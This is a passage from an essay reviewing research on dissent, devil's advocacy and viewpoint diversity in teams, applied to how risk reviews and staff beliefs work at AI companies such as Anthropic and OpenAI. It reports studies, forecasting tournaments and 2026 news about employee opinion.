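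| Source | Devil's advocacy compared with | What researchers measured | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemeth and colleagues, 2001 | A sincere dissenter using the same script | Solutions that individuals proposed | Sincere dissent |
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986 | Free discussion until everyone agreed | Quality of recommendations and assumptions | Devil's advocacy |
| Studies summarized by Valacich and Schwenk | An expert's proposal that nobody challenged | Group performance | Devil's advocacy |
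| *Productive conflict in group decision making*, 2002 | Real disagreement among members | Bias in the search for information | Real disagreement |

The results in the table are consistent with sincere dissent working best, assigned dissent second best and no dissent worst. Only the 2002 experiment included all three kinds of group, and it measured how they searched for information, so the full ranking is still unproven for decisions.

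### How well the results hold up

Later researchers have mostly tested related ideas on other tasks and have not repeated Nemeth's 2001 experiment, so there is very little data behind its specific finding that objections are less effective when people are asked to make them. The broader finding that real disagreement improves a group's judgment has been tested more. Two studies from the 1980s, by Wanous and Youtz and by Sniezek and Henry, found that groups made better decisions when their members' initial opinions were further apart. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that a wider spread of opinions also makes it more likely that someone starts near the right answer, so these studies cannot separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having one good judge. Their own hidden-profile experiment with pilots did separate the two, and disagreement helped modestly even when everyone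 began wrong.

Klocke then gave a modified version of the same pilot task to 30 groups of three people who already knew one another. In half of the groups, the facts led all three members to prefer the same wrong candidate, and in the other half each member preferred a different wrong candidate. Some groups also had training against common errors, which began with one of two jigsaw puzzles. In one puzzle, the most useful pieces were those that only one member had. In the other, each member first built a house alone, and its colour turned out to be wrong for the group. The experimenter then explained how the puzzle resembled a group decision.

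The training made groups discuss more facts and cling less to their first choices, but their decisions were no better. Disagreement improved decisions only in the groups without training. This might be chance, since each of the six conditions had only five groups, but it is not a clean replication. Klocke also found that decision quality was related to how individual members weighed and remembered the evidence, not to how the group discussed it. Disagreement made people argue more one-sidedly for their own candidates but judge the evidence more fairly in private. A meeting can therefore look biased and still leave its members better informed, so the minutes of a risk review may be a poor guide to whether the reviewers' judgment improved.

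Many of these experiments come from one overlapping group of German researchers, and Klocke borrowed their task, so the experiments are not fully independent. Most use tasks with a correct answer that the group can find by combining what its members know. The evidence that a sincere dissenter helps is strongest for tasks of that kind.

An organisation that cannot find a real dissenter may be able to build a habit of criticism in the group instead. Klocke cites an experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir in which groups first discussed a policy that nearly all their members disapproved of. This got them used to criticising, and they went on to make better decisions on a different problem. A similar exercise would be easy to run before a risk review.

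### Loyal members who object

Sincere dissent helps only if people with doubts speak up. Critics of AI companies expect devotion to the mission to silence these people, and Janis's model suggests the same. The social psychologist Dominic Packer has argued nearly the opposite in his normative conflict model.

A norm in this model is whatever most members of a group do. Members sometimes notice that the norm conflicts with another standard, for instance because it will hurt the group in the long run. Group Processes Lab's *Research Program* sets out Packer's reasoning about who then objects. Objecting is risky, since groups treat dissenters with suspicion and sometimes punish them. People who identify strongly with the group, meaning that they see membership as an important part of who they are, give more weight to its interests and so have more reason to take the risk. People who care less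 can more easily let the matter go or drift away.

The model predicts that even loyal members sometimes conform. *The Role of Emotions and Group Identification in Decision to Dissent* (Bükün, 2021) explains that, under this model, strongly identified members conform readily when they see nothing wrong. When they see harm, they may still go along unhappily if they think dissent would damage the group too much, which Packer calls uneasy conformity.

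Packer tested the idea in *Avoiding Groupthink*, a short 2009 article. He measured how strongly people identified with their group, how harmful they privately thought a problem was, whether they expected other members to agree with them, and how much concern they expressed publicly. Strongly identified members who were privately worried said so whether or not they expected agreement, while weakly identified members tended to stay silent.

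Packer and Chasteen (2010) reported four further studies in *Loyal Deviance*. In one, people recalled past disagreements in their groups, and strongly identified members gave the group's interest as their motive. In two experiments, participants thought about how a norm could harm either the group or themselves. Strongly identified members became more willing to dissent after thinking about harm to the group, but not after thinking about harm to themselves. The result was the same in the last study, where participants gave their opinions in what they believed was an online chat room.

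Later tests have supported the model in part. Bükün surveyed 362 employees and 282 students at a Turkish university. People who thought a common practice damaged the university's image were more likely to feel the conflict the model describes and to be angry about it. But the strength of their identification did not contribute to that conflict as Bükün had expected. Gutworth (2013), in *Applying the Normative Conflict Model to Organizational Deviance*, found that people who saw a gap between their group's norms and better standards could break the rules either constructively or destructively, depending on how committed they were to the organisation.

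*Voices of Loyal Members* (Jung and Choi, 2025) surveyed 455 cadets at a South Korean military school and their supervisors. Cadets who identified more with the school offered more suggestions and concerns, even after controlling for how well they got on with their supervisors and how supported they felt. Cadets who spoke up more also tended to get better performance ratings, but only if they identified strongly with the school. Supervisors apparently take criticism better from people who seem loyal to the organization.

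The school runs on an honour system that encourages cadets to speak up, so the result may not extend to places that discourage speaking up. The study is also a survey, so it cannot show that identification caused the cadets to speak up. Jung and Choi describe earlier research on loyalty and speaking up as mixed, and they cite a suggestion that loyal members may hold back until a problem is serious. For an AI model that can spread quickly once released, late objections would be much less useful than early ones.

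Packer's evidence weakens the claim that belief in a mission silences staff. It does little to answer the claim that they all share a blind spot, because loyal members object only to harm they can see. An employee devoted to Anthropic's mission may well protest a rushed release, but probably won't object to building frontier models at all.

### When opposed forecasters argue about AI risk

Few experiments have used questions as hard as those AI companies face. The closest are two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, had earlier tested Janis's cases. The institute brought together people who sincerely disagreed about whether AI could wipe out humanity.

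The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 80 experts, some of them in AI, and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. Next they joined mixed teams, and finally they read another team's arguments. Those who wrote the most persuasive arguments could win money.

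The median AI expert in the tournament put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster. Excluding seven people who answered zero, individual answers ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th. The institute reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

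The tournament had dozens of questions, so participants might not have spent enough time on this one. The institute therefore organised an adversarial collaboration in 2023, in which people with opposed views work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes 22 participants, half concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Both groups spent weeks reading, talking and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

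Neither side moved much toward the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. They agreed much more about the long term. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause severe harm in the next thousand years, including extinction, steep population decline and very low well-being. The sceptics gave 30 percent and the concerned group 40 percent, so much of the dispute was about how fast things would happen.

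The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI has since advanced faster than either group expected. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks, but the experts were closer. This is a reason to put less trust in the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, but it does not confirm the experts' 3 percent, since forecasters can be right about AI's capabilities and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

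These projects should discourage anyone who hopes that sincere dissent will correct a company's view of AI. The participants really disagreed, had time to persuade one another and, in the tournament, were offered money for doing so. The pilot experiments had a right answer that members could recognise once they had the facts. The forecasters had no such answer, because nobody can show today what AI will have done by 2100.

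The arguments may have been useful even though the forecasts did not converge. Nemeth claims that dissent widens people's thinking, while the projects mainly measured people's final forecasts. Someone may understand the other side far better and still reasonably give the same number. But two groups whose forecasts differ by more than a hundredfold cannot both be close to what the evidence supports, and it remained unclear after the arguments which group was further off. A company's reviewers who bring in an outside sceptic may also be unable to tell who is further off, and will still have to decide about the release.

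### Israel's devil's advocate office

Israeli military intelligence has gone further than most organisations in making dissent permanent. It set up a devil's advocate office after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in 1973. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of its research division, described it in a 2007 paper for the Brookings Institution. The office's staff were experienced officers whom the analysts respected. They wrote papers contradicting the prevailing assessment, and their memos went directly to the director of military intelligence and the main decision-makers. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the rest of the defence establishment thought unlikely.

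On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked from Gaza and surprised Israel again. The Israeli military's inquiry, published in February 2025, found that the military had believed for years that Hamas did not want a full-scale war. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan more than a year before the attack. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise matched the plan, and a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

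The office did not prevent a shared mistake, but that is weaker evidence against devil's advocacy than it seems. A fair judgment would need to consider what the office itself argued that summer, and the occasions since 1973 when it corrected an assessment and nothing newsworthy happened. The analyst's warning also counts against the view that sincere dissent is enough. The analyst sincerely disagreed, was well informed and turned out to be right, but lacked the rank to make anyone act. The Thiokol engineers were in much the same position the night before Challenger's launch.

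### Testing sincerity and loyalty in an AI company

If Nemeth is right, reviewers at an AI company will respond more to an objection that they think is sincere. A company could test this by copying Nemeth's method with the risk report for a model it has already released. Comparing real meetings would be a poor test, because people may be more likely to object sincerely when there is more to object to. The company would give reviewers the report with one written objection attached, tell half of them that a colleague believes it, and tell the other half that the colleague wrote it as an assignment. Then it would count the further tests and alternatives to release that each half asks for. If the two halves ask for about the same number, companies can keep assigning critics whether or not the critics believe their objections. A third set of reviewers who see no objection would show whether an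 assigned critic is better than none.

Researchers could test Packer's model by confidentially surveying staff about how strongly they identify with the company, whether they know of a practice they think could harm it, and whether they have objected to it. If the model is right, among staff who know of such a practice, those who identify most strongly should be the most likely to have objected. Critics who think devotion silences people predict the opposite. The survey should include former staff, because a company that drives out its loyal objectors would otherwise seem to have had none.

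The forecasting projects suggest that even long debates between staff and outside sceptics will barely change either side's estimate of the long-run danger from AI. Debates about questions that a test can settle in a few weeks, such as whether a safeguard stops a known attack, should bring the two sides much closer together. A company could check this by recording both sides' long-run and short-term estimates before and after each debate. If the long-run estimates converge as much as the short-term ones, either the forecasting projects were a poor guide or the outsiders were not very sceptical.

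## Viewpoint diversity in working teams

The experiments on dissent lasted minutes or hours, and most of the participants never had to work together again. Colleagues at a company work together for years, and can learn from one another's arguments, fall out or leave. Researchers can observe this in working teams, but they can rarely choose who works with whom. When teams with mixed viewpoints do better or worse, the cause may be some other difference in the people who join them.

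### How much diversity matters on average

*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 correlations between the two from 615 reports, found by searching in 13 languages. It was a registered report, so peer reviewers approved the plan before there were any results, and the researchers had less freedom to pick an analysis that made the results look better.

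The correlations can run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that diversity and performance are unrelated. The third column of the table converts each average into a chance, assuming that diversity and performance follow bell curves. The last column gives the range that should contain the true correlation in 80 percent of settings.

| Kind of diversity | Average correlation | Chance that the more diverse of two teams does better | Range across settings |
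|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic, mostly sex and age | 0.014 | 50.4% | −0.178 to 0.205 |
| Cognitive, mostly level and type of education | 0.020 | 50.6% | −0.171 to 0.212 |
| Job-related, mostly tenure and function | 0.042 | 51.3% | −0.150 to 0.233 |

Even job-related diversity explains less than 0.2 percent of the variation in performance. Wallrich's team had decided in advance that a correlation below 0.1 would be too small to matter, and all three average correlations are far below that. The demographic figure may be slightly too high, because only about a third of the expected clearly negative results had been published.

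The correlation between diversity and performance varies widely around these averages, depending on the setting. At a correlation of 0.2 the more diverse team would do better 56 percent of the time, and at −0.178 only 44 percent. Diversity helped more in research and development teams (0.058, compared with 0.020 elsewhere) and in countries where people defer less to authority. But none of the factors the researchers had planned to test explained more than 5 percent of the variation. They could not test whether diversity helps more when members feel safe speaking up, because too few studies had recorded whether they did. A company therefore cannot reliably predict whether a more diverse team will help it.

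The word "cognitive" is also misleading, because most of the correlations in that group concern education, not beliefs. Diversity in values is the closest category to viewpoint diversity, and it had no significant relationship with performance. Wallrich and colleagues also summarize an earlier meta-analysis, by Triana and colleagues, of 94 studies of differences in personality, values and culture. These differences again had about zero correlation with performance (−0.01), but teams with more of them had more conflict (0.14). Perhaps mixed teams know more but get on less well, and the two effects cancel out.

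### Teams with mixed politics

The few researchers who have studied differences of belief directly have mostly looked at politics, because donations, voter registrations and Wikipedia edits leave records.

*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2019) studied about 233,000 English Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. The researchers scored each editor from −1 to 1 according to how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They used the variance of the editors' scores to measure how politically mixed an article's team was. Articles with more mixed teams got higher quality grades from an algorithm, even after the researchers controlled for article length and the number of edits and editors.

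For political articles, one more unit of variance multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19, compared with about 2 for social issues and for science. But the variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase of that size would multiply the odds by about 1.12. The gap between subjects suggests that differences of belief help most when they bear on the task. If so, an AI company should care more about whether its reviewers disagree on AI than about how they vote.

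Editing conservative articles does not show that someone is conservative, because people also edit pages to correct the other side. To check how well edits reflect politics, Shi's team sent a survey to 500 editors and got 28 usable responses. The correlation between an editor's score and stated party was 0.35, so the score is a rough measure at best. Editors also choose what to work on. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer to work with opponents may differ from those who don't, so assigning people to mixed teams might not have the same benefit.

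On the discussion pages behind the articles, mixed teams argued at greater length about fewer topics, were less abusive and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules. Balance seems to have mattered, because some editors in the survey described lone contributors who tried to correct an article that a like-minded group maintained. Those disputes were more bitter and often ended in a ban. A company that adds one sceptic to a team of believers may recreate that situation. Wikipedia also has only one article on each topic, so people who want to influence it have to work with their opponents, but an AI researcher who loses an argument can leave and start a rival company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

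Fund managers are more like risk reviewers, since both have to judge an uncertain future. In *Identity, Diversity, and Team Performance*, Evans, Prado and colleagues (2020) studied US mutual funds run by teams between 1992 and 2016. They scored managers from −1 (donated only to Democrats) to 1 (donated only to Republicans), with 0 for no recorded donations. A team's diversity was half the average distance between each member's score and the rest. A Democratic donor and a Republican donor score 1, two Republican donors score 0, and a Republican donor paired with a non-donor scores 0.5.

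About four in five managers had no donation on record, so the measure depends mostly on treating non-donors as politically neutral. It counts two non-donors as identical even if they disagree about politics. But the main result was stronger in samples that excluded teams with no donors or included only teams with at least two.

Mixed teams earned higher returns, but it is unclear how much higher. In their 2021 revision, Evans and colleagues put the gap at about 1.8 percent a year in the introduction and 0.3 percent in the conclusion. The larger figure matches a comparison between teams that score 1 and teams that score 0. Since the average score was only 0.15, the gap between typical teams must be smaller.

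The study's strongest evidence comes from managers who ran several funds at once with different colleagues. The same manager, at the same time, did better in a more mixed team. This rules out the explanation that mixed teams attract better managers, although firms still chose the teams and may have had reasons that affected returns. When investors gave them more money, mixed teams were more likely to buy something new, whereas other teams mostly bought more of what they already held. Promotions and demotions followed results more closely for managers who differed politically from their colleagues, which Evans's team took as a sign that members of mixed teams watch one another more. The advantage in returns shrank sharply where state politics was highly polarized. Evans, Porras Prado and colleagues (2025) kept the main conclusion, that diverse teams do better, in the version published in Management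 Science.

Jankowski, Erlbruch and Tepe (2025), in *Partisan Homogeneity Does Not Increase Collaborative Corruption*, found that sharing a party did not make people more likely to engage in corruption together. This counts against the idea that like-minded teams might be laxer about misconduct because their members watch one another less closely than members of mixed teams do.

Two recent studies of startups contradict each other. *Political alignment in entrepreneurial teams* (Kovács and Sels, 2025) matched founders to voter registrations and found that companies with both Democratic and Republican founders were 7 percentage points more likely to have closed. Overall, 12 percent of the companies had closed. *Does Politics Matter in Entrepreneurship?* (de Figueiredo, Silverman and colleagues, 2026), an unpublished conference paper, reported that politically mixed teams did better.

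| | Kovács and Sels | de Figueiredo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | 1,125 across the United States, founded from 2015 to 2023 | More than 3,000 in California, with voter records from 2007 to 2019 |
| Founders included | Registered Democrats and Republicans | Also founders who belonged to neither party |
| Measure of success | Whether the company stayed open | Whether and how quickly it raised more money |

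Founders who belong to neither party may explain part of the difference. The best teams in the California study included Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans, and de Figueiredo's team suggest that nonpartisans help the others work together. Kovács and Sels had to leave nonpartisans out. The studies also measure success differently. Founders who argue might recognise a hopeless business sooner and shut it, which would count as failure in one study although it showed good judgment.

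### Groupthink symptoms in companies

Political difference is only an indirect indicator of groupthink, and a few researchers have looked directly for its symptoms in companies. Choi and Kim asked 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations to recall a crisis their team had faced in the past year. They answered questions about six of Janis's eight symptoms, the quality of the team's decision-making and how well the team had resolved the crisis.

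The symptoms of groupthink split into two sets, which suggests that groupthink is not a single condition. The first set was pressure on dissenters, rationalization and self-censorship. Teams with more of these symptoms decided less carefully (r = 0.44) and performed slightly worse, though the difference in performance could be chance. The second set was belief in the group's morality, the illusion of unanimity and the illusion of invulnerability. Teams with more of these reported more careful decisions and better performance (r = 0.47).

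Choi and Kim's questions partly explain this surprising result. They measured the illusion of unanimity by asking whether all members had completely agreed with the chosen solution, and the illusion of invulnerability by asking whether members had been confident of producing good solutions. A capable team that agreed on a sound plan would score as high as a deluded one. Success may also have biased members' memories, since people whose team survived a crisis are likely to recall it as united and confident. Choi and Kim had some members of each team rate the symptoms and others rate the performance, but everyone already knew how the crisis had ended.

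The study gives good reason not to treat unity and confidence in a staff survey as warning signs by themselves. Answers about whether staff criticise doubters or keep quiet would be more informative.

Randall Peterson, Philip Tetlock and three colleagues examined seven Fortune 500 companies in 1998, using a version of the Q sort that Tetlock had applied to Janis's cases. They described each company's top management team as it was when the company was doing well and as it was when the company was doing badly. Comparing each company with itself removes many of the differences that make firms hard to compare, though hindsight remains a problem.

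The successful teams broadly fit Janis's description of careful decision-making and the failing ones his description of groupthink, with important exceptions. Successful teams were often cohesive, took risks and had strong, opinionated leaders. Some failing teams debated so much that they broke into factions. The strong leaders of successful teams qualify the laboratory finding that directive leaders narrow discussion, although seven companies are too few to settle the question.

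### When dissent changes what a team does

In a 2001 paper, Carsten De Dreu and Michael West reported two studies, one of self-managed teams and one of teams that combined people from different functions. In both, teams with more minority dissent introduced more innovations, but only when members had a large part in making decisions. Otherwise, teams apparently did not act on the dissenters' ideas.

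This finding is relevant to how AI companies review their models, because at both Anthropic and OpenAI a few leaders decide after others have commented. Commenting may be too little participation in the decision to produce the effect that De Dreu and West found. However, they measured innovation, and a team can introduce many new ideas without judging danger any better.

### What disagreement costs

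*"Can't Stand Ya!" The Effect of Team Political Diversity on Team Performance* (Telkamp, Pahng and colleagues, 2026) studied 372 employees in 70 South Korean teams. The politically diverse teams had more personal conflict, which was associated with lower performance. The harm was smaller in teams whose climate welcomed diversity. Demographic differences can also divide a team. In a meta-analysis covering 38,304 teams, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues linked them to social categorization, in which members sort one another into "us" and "them".

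A 2003 meta-analysis by De Dreu and Laurie Weingart found that teams with more conflict tended to perform worse, whether the conflict was about the work or personal. Poor performance may well also cause teams to argue more, so the correlation may exaggerate the harm to an unknown degree.

Kovács and Sels found that professional golfers played worse when tournaments randomly grouped them with politically dissimilar players, especially when society was more polarized. Golfers make no decisions together, so any harm came from playing alongside these players and not from disagreement over the task. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than any of the team studies, but it shows only harm, since golfers have nothing to gain from one another's knowledge.

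Disagreement also takes time, as it did in the pilot-selection experiment. Kovács and Sels argue that startups are least able to absorb such delays because they need to decide quickly. But a few extra days do an AI company little harm compared with a release it can't undo, even if it is racing a rival.

Kovács and Sels cite a 1993 study by Wiersema and Bird in which top management teams with more varied members had higher turnover. They also interviewed a founder who had left a business partly because a partner had not complied with tax rules. If the people with minority views are the ones who leave, a company loses both its diversity and the people most likely to dissent.

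Mixed teams are also uncommon. In the Kovács and Sels data, 25 percent of founding teams were politically mixed. Random matching of all the founders would have made 46 percent mixed, and matching only founders of the same state, industry, sex, race, age group and experience would have made 30 percent mixed. So most of the sorting came from these shared characteristics, and less of it from a preference for political allies. If the same holds at AI companies, recruiting from different places would increase viewpoint diversity more than dropping a culture interview would.

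Teams that start out mixed may not stay that way. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or socialization*, used executives' political donations at 823 US firms between 2000 and 2022 to show that top management teams became more politically alike under a partisan chief executive. Part of the change came from executives who moved toward the chief executive's politics while working together. Because donations are public, some of these executives may have donated to please the chief executive without changing their own views. A company that hires for variety may have to keep doing so to maintain it.

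### A research field accused of thinking alike

Social psychology is a closer parallel to the AI companies than fund managers or startup founders are, because its critics say that researchers share beliefs about the things they study. Fund managers and founders may share a political party, but their work is not about politics.

In 2015 José Duarte and five colleagues, including Tetlock, argued that social psychology had lost nearly all its political diversity in fifty years and that its research had suffered. They attributed the loss to self-selection, a hostile climate and discrimination. In Yoel Inbar and Joris Lammers's 2012 survey of social and personality psychologists, about 6 percent of respondents called themselves conservative. More than a third said they would be at least somewhat inclined to prefer a liberal job candidate to an equally qualified conservative.

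Duarte's team were especially concerned about assumptions built into the research. They criticised a study that treated people as denying "environmental realities" if they disagreed with statements such as a prediction that an ecological catastrophe would happen soon if things continued as they were. Disagreeing with a forecast is not the same as denying a fact, but a reviewer who believed the forecast might not notice the difference. A test of an AI model can contain a similar assumption, for instance about which requests a dangerous user would make.

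The journal published replies from other researchers alongside the article. Most of these researchers agreed that the field was politically uniform and that this sometimes harmed its work. They mainly disputed the remedy, and Duarte's team conceded that increasing political diversity might be harder than they had thought.

Later studies tested this charge. In 2018 Orly Eitan and colleagues analysed a large sample of social psychology abstracts and found that they described conservatives more negatively than liberals and more often treated conservatism as the thing that needed explaining. Scientists whom the team had asked to predict the results got the direction right but overestimated the size of both differences. In 2020 Diego Reinero and colleagues looked at 194 psychology articles whose findings other researchers had tried to reproduce, and found that liberal-leaning results held up as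 often as conservative-leaning ones.

The bias was therefore real but smaller than psychologists believed, and critics of AI companies may also be overestimating bias there. Reinero's result is less reassuring than it looks, because repeating a study cannot reveal a question that nobody asked. Similarly, a safety test can produce consistent results and still miss the main danger. Psychologists publish their findings for opponents to check, but much of the evidence behind an AI company's decision stays inside the company.

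### What to expect from mixed review teams

These studies seldom measure whether a team avoids rare disasters. They measure investment returns, article grades, funding and ratings of teamwork, and a team can do well on all of these while running a small risk of catastrophe. Counting disasters instead would require too many cases. If one release in a hundred ended in disaster when like-minded teams reviewed it, and mixed teams halved that rate, a researcher would need about 4,700 releases reviewed by each kind of team to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards.

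A company could count smaller failures instead. Reviewers often work in separate teams on different dangers, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, so each release provides several cases. Before the review, members would privately estimate how dangerous the model is and how much more dangerous a rival's would be, which would show how much views differ within each team. Afterwards, they would record how much say they had in the decision. Six months later, someone outside the teams would list the serious problems that had emerged and check which ones the company had guarded against before release.

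The field studies suggest that teams with more diverse views will guard against more of these problems, but only where members with minority views have a real say. These teams will probably also take longer and report more personal friction. This prediction would be wrong if teams with diverse views do no better even when everyone has a say, or if they do just as well when executives decide alone.

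## How alike the staff of AI companies think

Most of the predictions so far assume that people at AI companies think alike. Critics usually treat this as obvious, and reporters have mostly written about one company. But there are at least four separate beliefs involved, and a person can hold some without the others:

- AI that surpasses humans at most things will arrive soon.
- Such AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction.
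- My own company should be at the front.
- Companies should slow or stop training more capable models.

Someone who accepts the first two beliefs may conclude that careful people should build the technology first, or that nobody should build it yet. In a release decision, fear of catastrophe is a reason for caution, while the belief that one's own company should lead is a reason to go ahead.

### Anthropic

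*Inside an AI prophet's secretive visions for humanity's future*, a November 2026 Washington Post article, is the main source for the idea that Anthropic's staff share a worldview. Its reporters found that people there took it as obvious that AI will inevitably supersede humans, which is close to the belief that superhuman AI is near. People there were just as certain that the United States must limit China's AI, which resembles the belief that one's own company should lead, but is about countries. Neither view is an estimate of how dangerous a particular model is. The Post's interviews show that these beliefs are common but not what share of the staff holds them.

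Some staff have said publicly that they fear a catastrophe. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September, wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports replies from two researchers still at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

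Hubinger and Marks work on safety, so they and their closest colleagues are probably more worried than the average employee. Marks's remark about seniority matters more because senior people make the risk judgments. The pattern may partly reflect when people joined. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. If early recruits now hold many of the senior posts, the people who decide on releases may be more alike than the staff as a whole.

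Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers moderate their language for the press but express fear in private. This differs from what McCauley called compliance, a gap between public and private opinion in which people hide their doubts from colleagues. The executives and researchers hide their fear from journalists but share it with colleagues, which is how Coxon knew about it.

Newer staff appear to be more varied. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. Five people who know the company, three of them former employees, told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The article's headline mentions effective altruists alongside "IPO hopefuls", people hoping to get rich from the stock market listing. Axios reported in August that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Some candidates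 pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, so some of the devotion they express may be rehearsed.

Nobody has counted how many employees have each motive, and one person can have several, such as fearing extinction and wanting valuable shares. Employees with different motives also don't necessarily hold different beliefs about risk. An engineer who joined for the money may have no opinion about extinction and accept whatever the safety teams conclude, in which case hiring that engineer adds no independent judgment.

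Anthropic's leaders spread their views partly by talking to everyone, as Amodei does every two weeks, and partly by example. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls that a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. Vendrov had decided to join after a long, friendly conversation with one of the co-founders about how to make AI go well. The co-founder told him flatly that he was wrong to think the government would act too late, saying that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted the co-founder.

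Vendrov warns that he is one person who held a junior job in 2022 and 2023, and that he is reconstructing conversations from memory, where emotional moments are the easiest to recall. He describes today's Anthropic as a huge organisation with many silos and secrets. Silos should let teams develop different views, but they also make it more likely that each team has facts the others need.

### Handing decisions to AI

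A dispute in November concerned a more unusual belief, that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a consensus on this among some Anthropic employees, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he also wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

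This opinion, shared by some employees, combines a forecast with a value judgment. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the view is extremely common in AI safety circles but that only some of the people who hold it think it is good. Employees may therefore agree that people will give up control to AI but disagree about whether to resist. Amodei has said both that society will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI and that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

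Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wants people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. The leaders of rival companies do say different things in public, but they also have commercial reasons to sound reassuring. Mills reports that some leaders are privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions because they fear it will feed a public backlash.

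### The other companies

The best evidence that staff disagree with their own leaders comes from OpenAI. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that political donations by OpenAI workers showed a split inside the company and lined up with those of its direct competitor, Anthropic. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, while Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants lighter AI rules.

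Donations are better evidence than remarks to reporters, because employees spend their own money and take a public position against a powerful colleague. But they don't show what employees who don't donate think, and people who give money over AI policy care about it unusually strongly. The size of the sums is also no guide to staff opinion. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) reports that AI companies and a small number of wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections.

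If the donors are typical of OpenAI's staff, some employees have more in common with people at Anthropic than with their own president. A company with such disagreement could use it in a safety review, provided people on both sides take part.

Meta has had prominent sceptics, including Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, who publicly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. In July 2026 a later chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed a statement calling for tools that could slow AI development. The two men held different jobs, and other staff may not have changed their minds.

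There is less evidence about Google DeepMind, where it is mostly comments by individual researchers, and least about xAI. Elon Musk controls xAI, but his opinions are poor evidence about its staff. He has long predicted, as Mills reports, that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", and he has backed technology to enhance the human brain so that people keep up.

The companies do differ on policy. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier AI lab that declined to sign an open letter to Washington that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led. But executives decide which letters a company signs, so differences like this mainly show what executives think.

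### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest public expression of staff opinion came on 28 July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of AI advancing faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It adds that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace AI development deliberately.

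The signers of the open letter did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had talked to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording for letting people sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt to the race, complained that the same wording played down the chance of extinction.

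A signature is therefore fairly good evidence that someone thinks AI progress may soon speed up sharply. It is weaker evidence that they fear extinction. On slowing down, it shows only that they want the option to exist. It also gives little indication of whether they think their own company should lead. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signers explicitly accept that no single lab can realistically drop out of the race, so someone who wants their employer to stay ahead can sign comfortably.

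The list of signers in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), saved on the evening of 28 July, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The table divides each company's number of signers by a headcount that the AI researcher Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn the same day and thezvi reprinted.

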